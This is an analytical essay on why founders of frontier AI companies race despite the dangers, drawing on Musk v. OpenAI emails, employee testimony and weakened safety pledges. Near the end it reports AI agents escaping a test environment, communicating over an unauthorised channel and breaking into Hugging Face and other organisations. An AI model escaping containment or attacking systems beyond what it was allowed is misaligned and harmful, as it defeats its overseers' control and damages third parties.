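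The nuclear example is encouraging in some ways. There are only a few frontier AI companies, an accident at one would hurt the rest, and outside experts could inspect them much as INPO inspects reactors. But AI companies compete for the same customers and researchers, and one that let a rival's engineers inspect it could give away its lead. Fewer regulators oversee AI companies, none has the kind of long-established power that lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut a plant, and the worst risks may be uninsurable. INPO could also count on the board of the company that ran Peach Bottom to act, whereas the board of Meta or SpaceX would need the founder's own votes to remove him.

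Tan predicted that a survivable disaster wouldn't slow an AI race because the winner would still take everything. Nuclear operators had no such prize to compete for after Three Mile Island, and each had more to lose from another accident than it could gain from cutting corners. They were also lucky that the accident did so little harm. The first bad AI accident may not be small, so AI companies might have to accept serious inspection before it happens.

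## What founders and employees have said: emails, court records and interviews

We can sometimes learn what the founders of the AI companies wanted from their own words, but not from studies of other industries. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made public hundreds of pages of private emails, texts and notes, and a few employees have spoken publicly about their work.

Some of these statements are better evidence than others. A private email from 2015 is usually a better guide to a founder's motives in 2015 than an interview he gives ten years later, when he has shares to sell. His own words are better evidence than someone else's report of them. Statements also deserve more attention when the speaker sacrifices something to make them, so an engineer who gives up money to call her company reckless deserves more attention than a chief executive who says his product will change the world.

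Private statements are imperfect evidence too. Founders use emails to recruit, flatter and bargain with each other, and each side in a lawsuit publishes the passages that help its case. Many conversations also leave no record. In the comments on *OpenAI Email Archives*, one reader of other leaked emails argued that powerful people never really sit down to discuss the consequences of what they are doing. Another commenter replied that Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of AI, and had met him, and that OpenAI's founders had clearly discussed the subject at length.

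### "Someone other than Google"

In February 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In a second post soon afterwards, he asked governments to regulate it.

Three months after the first post, Altman emailed Musk. He said he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and the staff could earn as much as at a start-up. A forum user reproduced the email in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

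This is the argument that anyone running an AI company would do the same, but Altman didn't have one yet, so no investors, customers or board were pushing him to keep up with Google. Competition better explains why the head of an existing company carries on than why someone starts another one.

A month later Altman proposed that five people should govern the project: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. All five were men who had founded technology companies. In unclear cases, they would decide how to use the technology "for the good of the world". The plan is a strong example for critics of the industry's composition, although OpenAI never adopted it. In the same email, Altman sensibly suggested paying researchers in shares of Y Combinator's start-ups, so that their wealth wouldn't depend on what they built.

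Musk's fear of Google was more personal. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes a late-night argument between Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page at a party in Napa Valley. Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in evolution, and accused Musk of being "speciesist" for treating silicon-based life as inferior. Tegmark says he was there, but he isn't a neutral witness because Musk had given $10 million to the institute he runs. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places the argument at a birthday party in 2013, while The New York Times places it at one in 2015. Page doesn't appear to have given his own version in public.

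By February 2016 Musk was telling his colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". If it won, he wrote, it would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". He offered no evidence that Hassabis held such a philosophy. A few days earlier he had said it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". Although that may be a good rule for selling cars, two cautious AI leaders who both follow it will each expect the other to race, and so will race themselves.

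The rivalry began before OpenAI's public announcement. On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make his recruits "massive counteroffers", and suggested raising everybody's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Even then, some staff could have earned far more elsewhere. Brockman, a co-founder, wrote that a member of the founding team had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's laboratory, compared with $275,000 and some shares at OpenAI.

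The emails also show how the founders' private statements compared with what they told the press. In January 2016 someone whose name is blacked out warned Musk that publishing OpenAI's research might make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, the company's research chief, replied to his colleagues that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk wrote back, "Yup." Two months later Brockman drafted a fairly similar answer for Wired, which also said that OpenAI might hold back dangerous technology but left out recruitment.

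### Control and money

By the summer of 2017 OpenAI's founders had decided they needed far more computing power. In July Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that OpenAI should "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", and that the hardware for AGI could cost less than $10 billion. Nine days later Musk forwarded an article about China's plans for AI and called them "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed and set out a path for OpenAI from non-profit to for-profit company to government project.

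They then argued over who would run the for-profit company. OpenAI (2024), in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, accuses Musk of demanding "absolute control" and quotes him as saying he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". In the full email, printed below the quotation, Musk's sentence continues "but this will change quickly", and he then describes a board of sixteen on which he would have 25% of the influence.

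Sutskever and Brockman didn't believe Musk would give up control. On 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that they had been afraid to raise their concerns. They shared Musk's worry that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", but said Musk's own terms would let him become a dictator if he chose. They told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgement. They didn't understand why he cared so much about the title of chief executive, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also admitted that they had let the prospect of making money in two or three years influence their own decisions.

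This is probably the most revealing document in the collection because its writers had so much to lose by sending it. They criticised themselves to the two people they most needed, and nine minutes later Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying.

Brockman and Sutskever never got a clear answer about Altman's motives. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes later reporting that Altman made a secret deal with them to become chief executive, promising to resign in certain circumstances. The allegation is secondhand, but it would fit their doubts.

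Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's private journal. Roytburg (2026), in *Musk vs. Altman*, reports that the judge quoted from it in the order that sent the case to trial. In September 2017 Brockman saw a chance to "get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November he wrote that it would be "nice to be making the billions". He also wrote that he couldn't say they were committed to the non-profit, because if they became a "b-corp" (a company with a public purpose) three months later, "then it was a lie".

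OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints more of the November entries and argues that Musk's lawyers misread them. Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the non-profit on his terms, which included two more board seats for him and a promise not to quit. OpenAI says that Brockman was explaining why it would be dishonest to agree, and that he and Sutskever never did. The longer extract partly supports this. Brockman also wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the non-profit from Musk and convert it without him. But he predicted that Musk would be right to say they "weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting a for-profit company.

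Brockman had no customers to impress in his private journal, so the entries are good evidence that he wanted to be rich. They are weaker evidence that money determined what he did, because people write down many thoughts they don't act on. He did become rich; according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026), he testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion.

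In January 2018, when Musk complained that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google, Brockman sent him a long plan. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, adding that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. He put this under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called "our biggest tool". The same plan would have increased the staff from about 40 to 900 in four years. Brockman seems to have believed in safety and also to have seen it as useful to OpenAI.

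He also thought that OpenAI alone was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years, which it did not do. Six months earlier Sutskever had promised to completely solve adversarial examples (images altered slightly to fool an AI) by the end of August, and researchers are still working on them. His forecast of convincing chatbots within three years was much more accurate. Both men were roughly right about how capable AI would become but much too hopeful about making it safe. They were writing to their main donor and had reason to sound confident, but this is the kind of optimism that worries critics of founders.

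### What the court decided

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, and OpenAI created its for-profit arm a year later. He sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity". He asked the court to remove both men from their posts, undo the restructuring and return more than $130 billion to the non-profit (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, a jury of nine unanimously found that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary, jurors had to skip the other questions on the verdict form if they found the claims out of time. They therefore never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality", according to CBS News'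 *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, and said he would appeal.

Musk had not filed a notice of appeal by October 2026. To appeal while the rest of the case is open, he needs the judge to issue a separate final judgment on the claims he lost, and she had not done so. The remaining claims concern competition law and include the allegation that OpenAI and Microsoft tried to shut out rivals such as xAI. OpenAI has made counterclaims, which Musk denies, and the judge has appointed a mediator to try to settle everything. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* describes an appeal in a different case, about trade secrets.

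The verdict therefore supports neither side's account of the motives involved. The trial did show that Musk gave OpenAI less than he had promised. In November 2015 he told Brockman to announce $1 billion in funding and offered to "cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide". Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that in court he put his contribution at $38 million.

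Gold and Delouya also mention texts in which Musk and Zuckerberg discussed trying to buy OpenAI together. The texts may interest people who ask why the heads of AI companies don't simply talk to each other about slowing down, since these two were evidently able to talk about a deal while running rival companies.

### The ideologies

Critics often trace the founders' conduct to a belief system, but they disagree about which one.

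Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to help lead Google's work on AI ethics, and the philosopher Émile Torres set out the broadest version in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The letters stand for seven overlapping movements:

- Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to enhance themselves, and Extropianism was its exuberant Californian branch.
- Singularitarianism expects machines to outgrow human intelligence soon, while modern cosmism hopes that minds will spread through space.
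- Rationalism is an online movement devoted to better reasoning, and effective altruism tries to do as much good as possible with limited money.
- Longtermism gives great weight to the people who might live in the distant future.

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, donors and ideas, inherited a habit of ranking people by intelligence from twentieth-century eugenics, and drive the effort to build AGI. They also object that nobody can properly test a machine meant to do everything, and would prefer developers to build systems with a definite purpose.

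The connections between people are real. DeepMind's founders, for example, met their early investor Peter Thiel through a conference of singularitarians. In a 2023 reply to earlier versions of the thesis, Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, compared it to a conspiracy theory and complained that it ignores the left-wing tradition in transhumanism. The bundle also includes people who want opposite things, which is a bigger problem for the thesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than almost anyone to start the Rationalist movement, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. The thesis may explain why some people took AGI seriously when others dismissed it, but it doesn't predict which of them will race to build it.

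*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), a statement of effective accelerationism by two writers known as Beff Jezos and bayeslord, argues that the laws of thermodynamics favour civilisations that capture more energy, and that people should help this process along. The two claim no particular loyalty to biological life. Jezos turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had founded a company that designs AI chips. He defends the movement partly because he thinks slowing AI down would leave it under the control of a few companies and governments, which he considers the greater danger.

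The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar case to a wider audience in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He argued that slowing AI would cause preventable deaths, which he called "a form of murder". The argument depends almost entirely on how dangerous one thinks AI is. If faster progress would save a million lives a year, a one-year delay would cause as many deaths, on average, as a 0.0125% chance of killing all eight billion people alive today. The delay would save lives overall if the extra year of care reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.0125 percentage points. Andreessen can ignore this calculation because he regards the idea of AI deciding to kill everyone as a "category error".

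A third group thinks that AI should eventually take over from humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would be our descendants. In a 2023 talk, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the trial-and-error method of training AI, told people to prepare for the succession but not to fear it. Defenders say that good parents don't insist on their children resembling them. But parents don't usually expect their children to kill them, and we don't know whether such machines would feel anything. If Tegmark's account is accurate, Page held a version of this view. A leader with this view would count some outcomes as successes that most people would call disasters, so better information about the danger might not change his mind. None of the current heads of the seven companies has publicly endorsed human extinction, so this view explains the behavior of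 at most a few people.

The most important belief at the companies themselves is a more modest one, that somebody will build powerful AI regardless, so people who care about safety should be in front. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic adds that some dangers may appear only in the most advanced systems, so researchers need access to those systems to study them. A safety-minded company at the frontier can also show regulators and competitors what is possible. The usual objection is that such a company speeds up the race it worries about. Its founders may also forget, like the players in Camerer and Lovallo's market game, that their rivals entered for the same reason.

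### What employees report

The first interview studies of dissent inside technology companies were about ethics staff, who were more frustrated than ideological. For *Owning Ethics*, Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd (2019) interviewed people whose job was to handle ethical problems in Silicon Valley. They found that companies tended to assume clever engineers could solve these problems and the market would reward the solutions. Sanna Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found that staff struggled to get attention when their colleagues cared about launch dates and measurable results. Frequent reorganisations undid their work, and those who raised concerns took a personal risk. These studies predate the present race between frontier laboratories, and people who volunteer to talk about ethics may be unusually unhappy. Still, the findings suggest that ordinary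 product deadlines can override good intentions even when nobody is thinking about extinction risk.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention. The 27-year-old mathematician had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. His posts passed 100 million views within days. *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, in International Business Times, is the fullest report of what he wrote. He said many people at OpenAI hadn't really absorbed how much was at stake. People at Anthropic, he said, understood it very well but raced anyway, in what he called a "hubristic gamble", because they trusted nobody else to be careful.

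If he is right, OpenAI's problem is mostly that it misjudges the risk. Anthropic's staff see the danger and accept it because they think a rival would be worse.

Coxon gave up Anthropic shares to say this. He told Axios that he had left before any of them vested, Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* adds that he had been there for four months and needed to stay for six. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) puts his time at the company at three years, but that was his total at Anthropic and OpenAI. He still holds OpenAI shares, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat*, but he attacked both companies, so he can't have expected to profit much from those shares, though he did gain a very large audience.

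He said that he himself had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he warned about what would happen as the pressure increased: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also said that people in the industry sometimes exaggerate the threat from rivals and from China to justify going faster, which suggests that companies encourage some of their own fear of competitors.

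Coxon's most famous claim, that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030, was at first hearsay about unnamed colleagues. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), then publicly confirmed part of it. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that his own estimate of the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade was more than 10%. He said that current models were not an extinction threat and that Anthropic was "trying its best", but that it had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

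Hubinger's reply is harder to dismiss than Coxon's posts because he was speaking for himself, still worked at the company, and was admitting a serious weakness in his own field ten weeks before the company listed its shares. But one senior researcher's estimate doesn't show what Amodei thinks or how typical the view is.

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who campaigns against the harms of technology, has told much more lurid stories about executives' private motives. On the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in 2025, he described what a friend had learned by questioning leading people in AI. When pressed, they supposedly said that digital life would inevitably replace biological life and that this would be good, and they found it thrilling to light the fire. Harris also spoke of a company co-founder who would accept a 20% chance of killing everyone for an 80% chance of utopia.

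Harris was repeating what a friend had told him about people he didn't name, so nobody can check the wording or ask them what they meant. If a named founder had written the same thing in an email, it would settle a good part of the argument about recklessness. It's best to treat the story as a reason to put the question to founders directly.

### Five motives

Founders and their critics repeatedly mention five motives, and most founders probably have several of them. One way to tell the motives apart is to ask what each would lead a person to do if all the rivals slowed down and could prove they had.

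| Motive | An example in a founder's own words | What it predicts if every rival slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Brockman: "what will take me to $1B?" | Slow down only if it pays |
| Glory | Brockman, on Musk: "we can outperform him even at something he's great at" | Keep going, since winning has become easier |
| Mission | Brockman: "Our goal and mission are fundamentally correct" | Depends on whether delay or disaster seems the bigger threat to the mission |
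| Inevitability | Altman, on whether anyone can stop AI: "almost definitely not" | Reconsider, since the belief now looks wrong |
| Fear of a worse winner | Musk, on DeepMind: "If they win, it will be really bad news" | Slow down, unless the rival might start again |

A founder's sense of mission can encourage either haste or caution. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei argued that powerful AI could compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten. He has also said that his father died of a disease that became much more treatable a few years later. Someone with that experience could be impatient for unselfish reasons, and also have a strong reason not to ruin the technology through carelessness.

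Believing that somebody else will build a dangerous machine removes an objection to building it, but doesn't by itself motivate anyone to do so. Altman still needed a reason to think the world would be better off if he built it, and his reason was that the alternative was Google.

Fear of a worse winner is harder to classify because it is both a belief and a response to competition. Suppose a founder thinks that her own system would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster and her rival's 20%, and that she would win if she entered the race. If the rival is certain to build his system, she halves the danger by entering. If he would otherwise stop, she raises it from nothing to 10%. If she thought his system was as safe as hers, she would not have this reason to enter even if he were racing. The motive therefore requires both a rival who is racing and a low opinion of him, which is called enmity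 in race models.

Both sides of the argument about founders can use this evidence. Those who blame incentives can point out that the fear would disappear if the rival stopped. Those who blame culture can reply that the low opinion of Hassabis may have come from an argument at a party, and that a founder who thought better of him might have given his money to DeepMind.

The past decade suggests that this fear also produces more competitors. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they feared Google. The founders of Anthropic left OpenAI after disagreements about how to develop AI safely. Musk, who had come to distrust both Google and OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023. Each new company gave the others another rival to worry about. The founders may have been right about each other's faults, but four companies ended up competing, when Altman had first worried about Google alone.

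### Is the doom just marketing?

A more cynical view is that founders don't believe their own warnings. Saying that a product might end the world implies that it is extremely powerful, which impresses investors and makes the present faults of chatbots look trivial. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen adds that some executives hope to profit from the fear, because small competitors couldn't afford the licences that governments might demand in response.

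There is some evidence of calculation. In June 2015, while preparing a public letter about regulating AI, Altman advised Musk that the "right plan" was to hold it back until their laboratory was under way. As noted above, Brockman saw the moral high ground as a tool. In 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to license the most powerful models, and a month later Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI law.

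But the founders were saying much the same thing in private, years before they had anything to sell. In February 2023 Altman texted Musk that his public attacks on OpenAI hurt, and Musk apologised but replied that "the fate of civilization is at stake". Keeping up a sales pitch in a text to a competitor would be strange. If the warnings were marketing, executives should also sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon reports that they tone down their language for the press and admit their fear among colleagues. That part of his account is hearsay, but Hubinger's reply makes it easier to believe.

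The warnings also create problems for companies that an ordinary advertising campaign would avoid. They make regulation more likely, and although a leading company may survive regulation better than a small one, it can't be sure of writing the rules. They also attract employees who take the danger seriously and may object to the company's plans. In January 2018 Altman told Musk that members of the safety team had raised "a lot of concerns" about a plan to raise money by selling a cryptocurrency. OpenAI dropped the plan within weeks, though Musk and others had also lost enthusiasm for it. Some of these employees eventually leave. Coxon left with a public denunciation, and the founders of Anthropic left OpenAI to build what became its strongest competitor.

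The warnings don't seem to have deterred investors. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion on its first day of trading, ten weeks after Hubinger gave his estimate. The warnings may even have helped by convincing buyers that the technology was important, but that wouldn't mean the people who gave them were lying.

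## Different companies under the same pressure: what became of their safety commitments

The founders of the leading AI companies started with different beliefs about the danger. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over how to develop AI safely, and Musk had warned for years that AI could end civilisation, while Zuckerberg called such warnings irresponsible in 2017. Their companies have since competed for the same chips, customers and researchers, so comparing them is a rough natural experiment. If the companies now act alike, incentives probably explain more than founders do, but if they still differ in the way the founders' beliefs would predict, culture explains more.

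Comparing these companies can't cleanly separate the effects of culture from those of market pressure. There are only a few of them, and their founders know one another. People from OpenAI started Anthropic and Thinking Machines, a former DeepMind researcher runs Mistral, and Google owns part of Anthropic. Companies that act alike may therefore share a culture as well as a market. Differences are also ambiguous, because a company that is behind may be less willing to wait than one that is ahead.

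If the same people run a company throughout and its safety promises weaken as rivals catch up, a change of personnel can't be the reason. Anthropic still has all seven of its founders, so it is a better test case than OpenAI, which has lost most of its founders.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI introduced itself in December 2015 as a non-profit with no need to earn money for investors. Its charter, published in April 2018, promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter suggests that this might typically apply when the other project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

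The clause was a sensible answer to race dynamics, since a race between two companies ends if one joins the other. But OpenAI kept the right to decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to building AGI, and a company's leaders will rarely conclude that their main competitor is more responsible than they are.

A year later OpenAI set up a for-profit arm to raise money for computers. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that went to the non-profit. This worked rather like the windfall clause in the race models, because it reduced the private reward for coming first.

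The non-profit's board still had the power to dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors removed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, offered jobs to him and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale, which the crisis put at risk. Altman returned within five days, and three of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

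The dispute wasn't straightforwardly about safety. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later alleged that Altman had withheld information for years, and said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The Information reported that the directors approached Anthropic about a merger during the crisis and that Amodei declined. If that report is correct, the approach was the closest OpenAI has come to doing what its charter describes.

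The crisis is good evidence for the incentives explanation, though it concerns the incentives of staff and a supplier more than those of the chief executive. The directors' legal power was of little use once the staff threatened to leave, because most of the company's value would have gone with them. Staff loyalty to Altman may have mattered as well as the money, and a less popular chief executive might not have come back.

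In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team. In April 2025 the company added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities. The clause allowed OpenAI to relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI first said so publicly.

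In October 2025 OpenAI finished turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on returns. The non-profit received a stake of about 26% and kept its power over the board. Under the old cap, the non-profit would have collected nearly all the profit from an enormous success, so the restructuring made coming first more valuable to investors. However, Delaware's attorney general insisted that directors consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security.

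### Anthropic and the pledge to pause

Anthropic could not sustain its early restraint. It trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and reserved it for safety research, explaining later that it did not want to speed up progress in AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the market leader. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023. It argued that the gap between Claude and other public systems had by then narrowed enough to make a release less harmful.

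In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models by how dangerous they could be and required stronger protection at each level. Anthropic pledged to pause training if its ability to build models got ahead of its ability to protect them. At first the pledge did not depend on what rivals did, but a footnote in the October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the danger.

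Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic would now consider a pause only if it had a significant lead. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular reports on risk. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that stopping would have helped nobody while competitors kept going.

This is Tan's argument, made by people who had left OpenAI to be more careful. The founders hadn't changed, but by 2026 the company had far more to lose and rivals a few months behind. They might also have learned from events, since in 2023 they could hope that other companies and governments would adopt similar pledges and make them binding, but by 2026 that looked unlikely.

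The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which reviewers grade AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making them depend on what competitors did. It called this a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that voluntary safety commitments were eroding before governments had built anything to replace them.

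In the same week as version 3.0, however, Anthropic kept a different promise. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude without Anthropic's bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Incentives alone don't easily explain Anthropic's refusal, because both companies faced the same customer and the same threat. A reputation for principle may have helped Anthropic with other customers and with recruits, but its leaders couldn't have known that this would outweigh the lost federal business.

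### Founders inside and outside a large company

Demis Hassabis had strong views about safety but little power to enforce them. When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they obtained a promise of an ethics board and a ban on military use. They then spent years negotiating for more independence, without success. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote, citing global competition for leadership in AI. Outsiders can't tell whether he had changed his mind or was defending his employer's decision. The index's reviewers say it remains unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release if senior executives disagreed.

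Musk and Zuckerberg had no such obstacle, since each controls his company's votes. In March 2023, less than two weeks after registering xAI, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and nothing in its procedures linking dangerous test results to release decisions. xAI's rank fell from fourth to seventh. Meta rose from sixth to fourth after publishing a fuller account of the risks it looks for, though the reviewers also criticised it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee.

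Musk warned of catastrophe, yet on this measure his company has a worse safety record than the one run by the man who dismissed the warnings. Anthropic's founders gave warnings similar to Musk's and built a quite different company. A founder's statements about the danger are therefore a poor guide to how his company handles it, even when nobody can overrule him.

### A woman chief executive, and companies abroad

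Thinking Machines is the best-known well-funded AI laboratory led by a woman. Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer, ran the company for a weekend after Altman's dismissal, and left in 2024. She founded Thinking Machines in February 2025, and The Information reported that her vote outweighs those of the other directors combined. Thinking Machines promised to share code and data with outside safety researchers. Its first product, Tinker, helps people adapt open models that others have trained.

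That differs somewhat from the companies racing to build the largest models, but one would expect as much from a newcomer with less money. Thinking Machines had no pledge to pause, and the index doesn't include the company. Murati also learned the business at OpenAI and raised money from the same kind of investors. One young company under a leader with that background is too little evidence to show whether women would handle the race differently.

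The Chinese companies are a more useful comparison because their founders mostly built their careers outside Silicon Valley. DeepSeek grew out of Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, which paid for its early work, so no venture capitalists were demanding rapid growth. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to use, which Liang has described as a matter of culture more than business. It still got an F, and it has published no safety framework or whistleblower policy.

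Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two other Chinese developers, ranked above xAI, but the reviewers credited this largely to Chinese regulation, which requires security assessments before a public launch. They called leaving everything to the government "complete passivity". Mistral came last, although Europe regulates AI strictly and researchers founded the company. Careless companies have thus appeared under three legal systems, and their founders have little in common except that they are men trying to catch up with better-funded rivals.

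### Where the companies still differ

The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The Future of Life Institute's summary gives these grades for the seven companies in the earlier comparison of leaders:

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F | D- | F |
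| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D | F | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F | F | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D | D- | D- |

According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and the third-placed company 2.01, on a scale where a C is worth 2 and a B is worth 3. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is a little more than a third of a letter grade. Its lead over xAI is much larger, and neither the law nor a shortage of money explains that gap, since both are American companies with enormous resources.

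Companies' grades differ most on information sharing and governance, where Anthropic gets a B or better and others get a D- or an F. They differ least on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling very powerful AI, and where no company gets more than a D+. A company gives up relatively little by publishing a document, but it could lose its place in the market by refusing to build the next model. Four companies with quite different founders backed away from their promises on that question. A founder's beliefs seem to matter more when the company gives up little by acting on them. But the low grades on existential safety may also mean that nobody knows how to control such systems yet, whatever a company's culture.

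The index has other limits. A panel of seven experts graded the companies with weights of their own choosing, and the evidence ends on 3 June 2026. Companies that answer surveys and publish a lot will tend to score better than companies that do the same safety work but disclose less. The institute is also a campaigning group, though it doesn't appear to have favoured Musk, a past donor, whose company got a failing grade.

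OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. These grades make that commitment awkward, because reviewers thought OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, was the more careful company, and the two are close in ability. OpenAI has not offered to stop competing. It could reply that AGI is still more than two years away or that Anthropic doesn't share its values, and since OpenAI judges both conditions, nobody can prove it wrong.

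### From the Hugging Face attack to the autumn

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

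By the end of the month more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei, had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to control the speed of AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) collected the objections. The sharpest was that the signatories were asking Washington to stop work they could in theory stop themselves. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, notes that people became far more alarmed as details of the attack emerged, including the news that OpenAI had trained models for months without noticing that the models shared a channel.

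OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on models meant for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the run restarted on 28 August. Six days later, the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. After its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests, Anthropic stopped its outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

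These pauses were short, but neither company waited for the other. A leader who thought any delay would let a rival win would not have paused. Both companies had also just had embarrassing accidents, and another one could have brought lawsuits or new laws, so self-interest alone might explain the pauses.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was advancing much faster because it had begun to help build its successors. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet. He proposed that every company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that governments then seek agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

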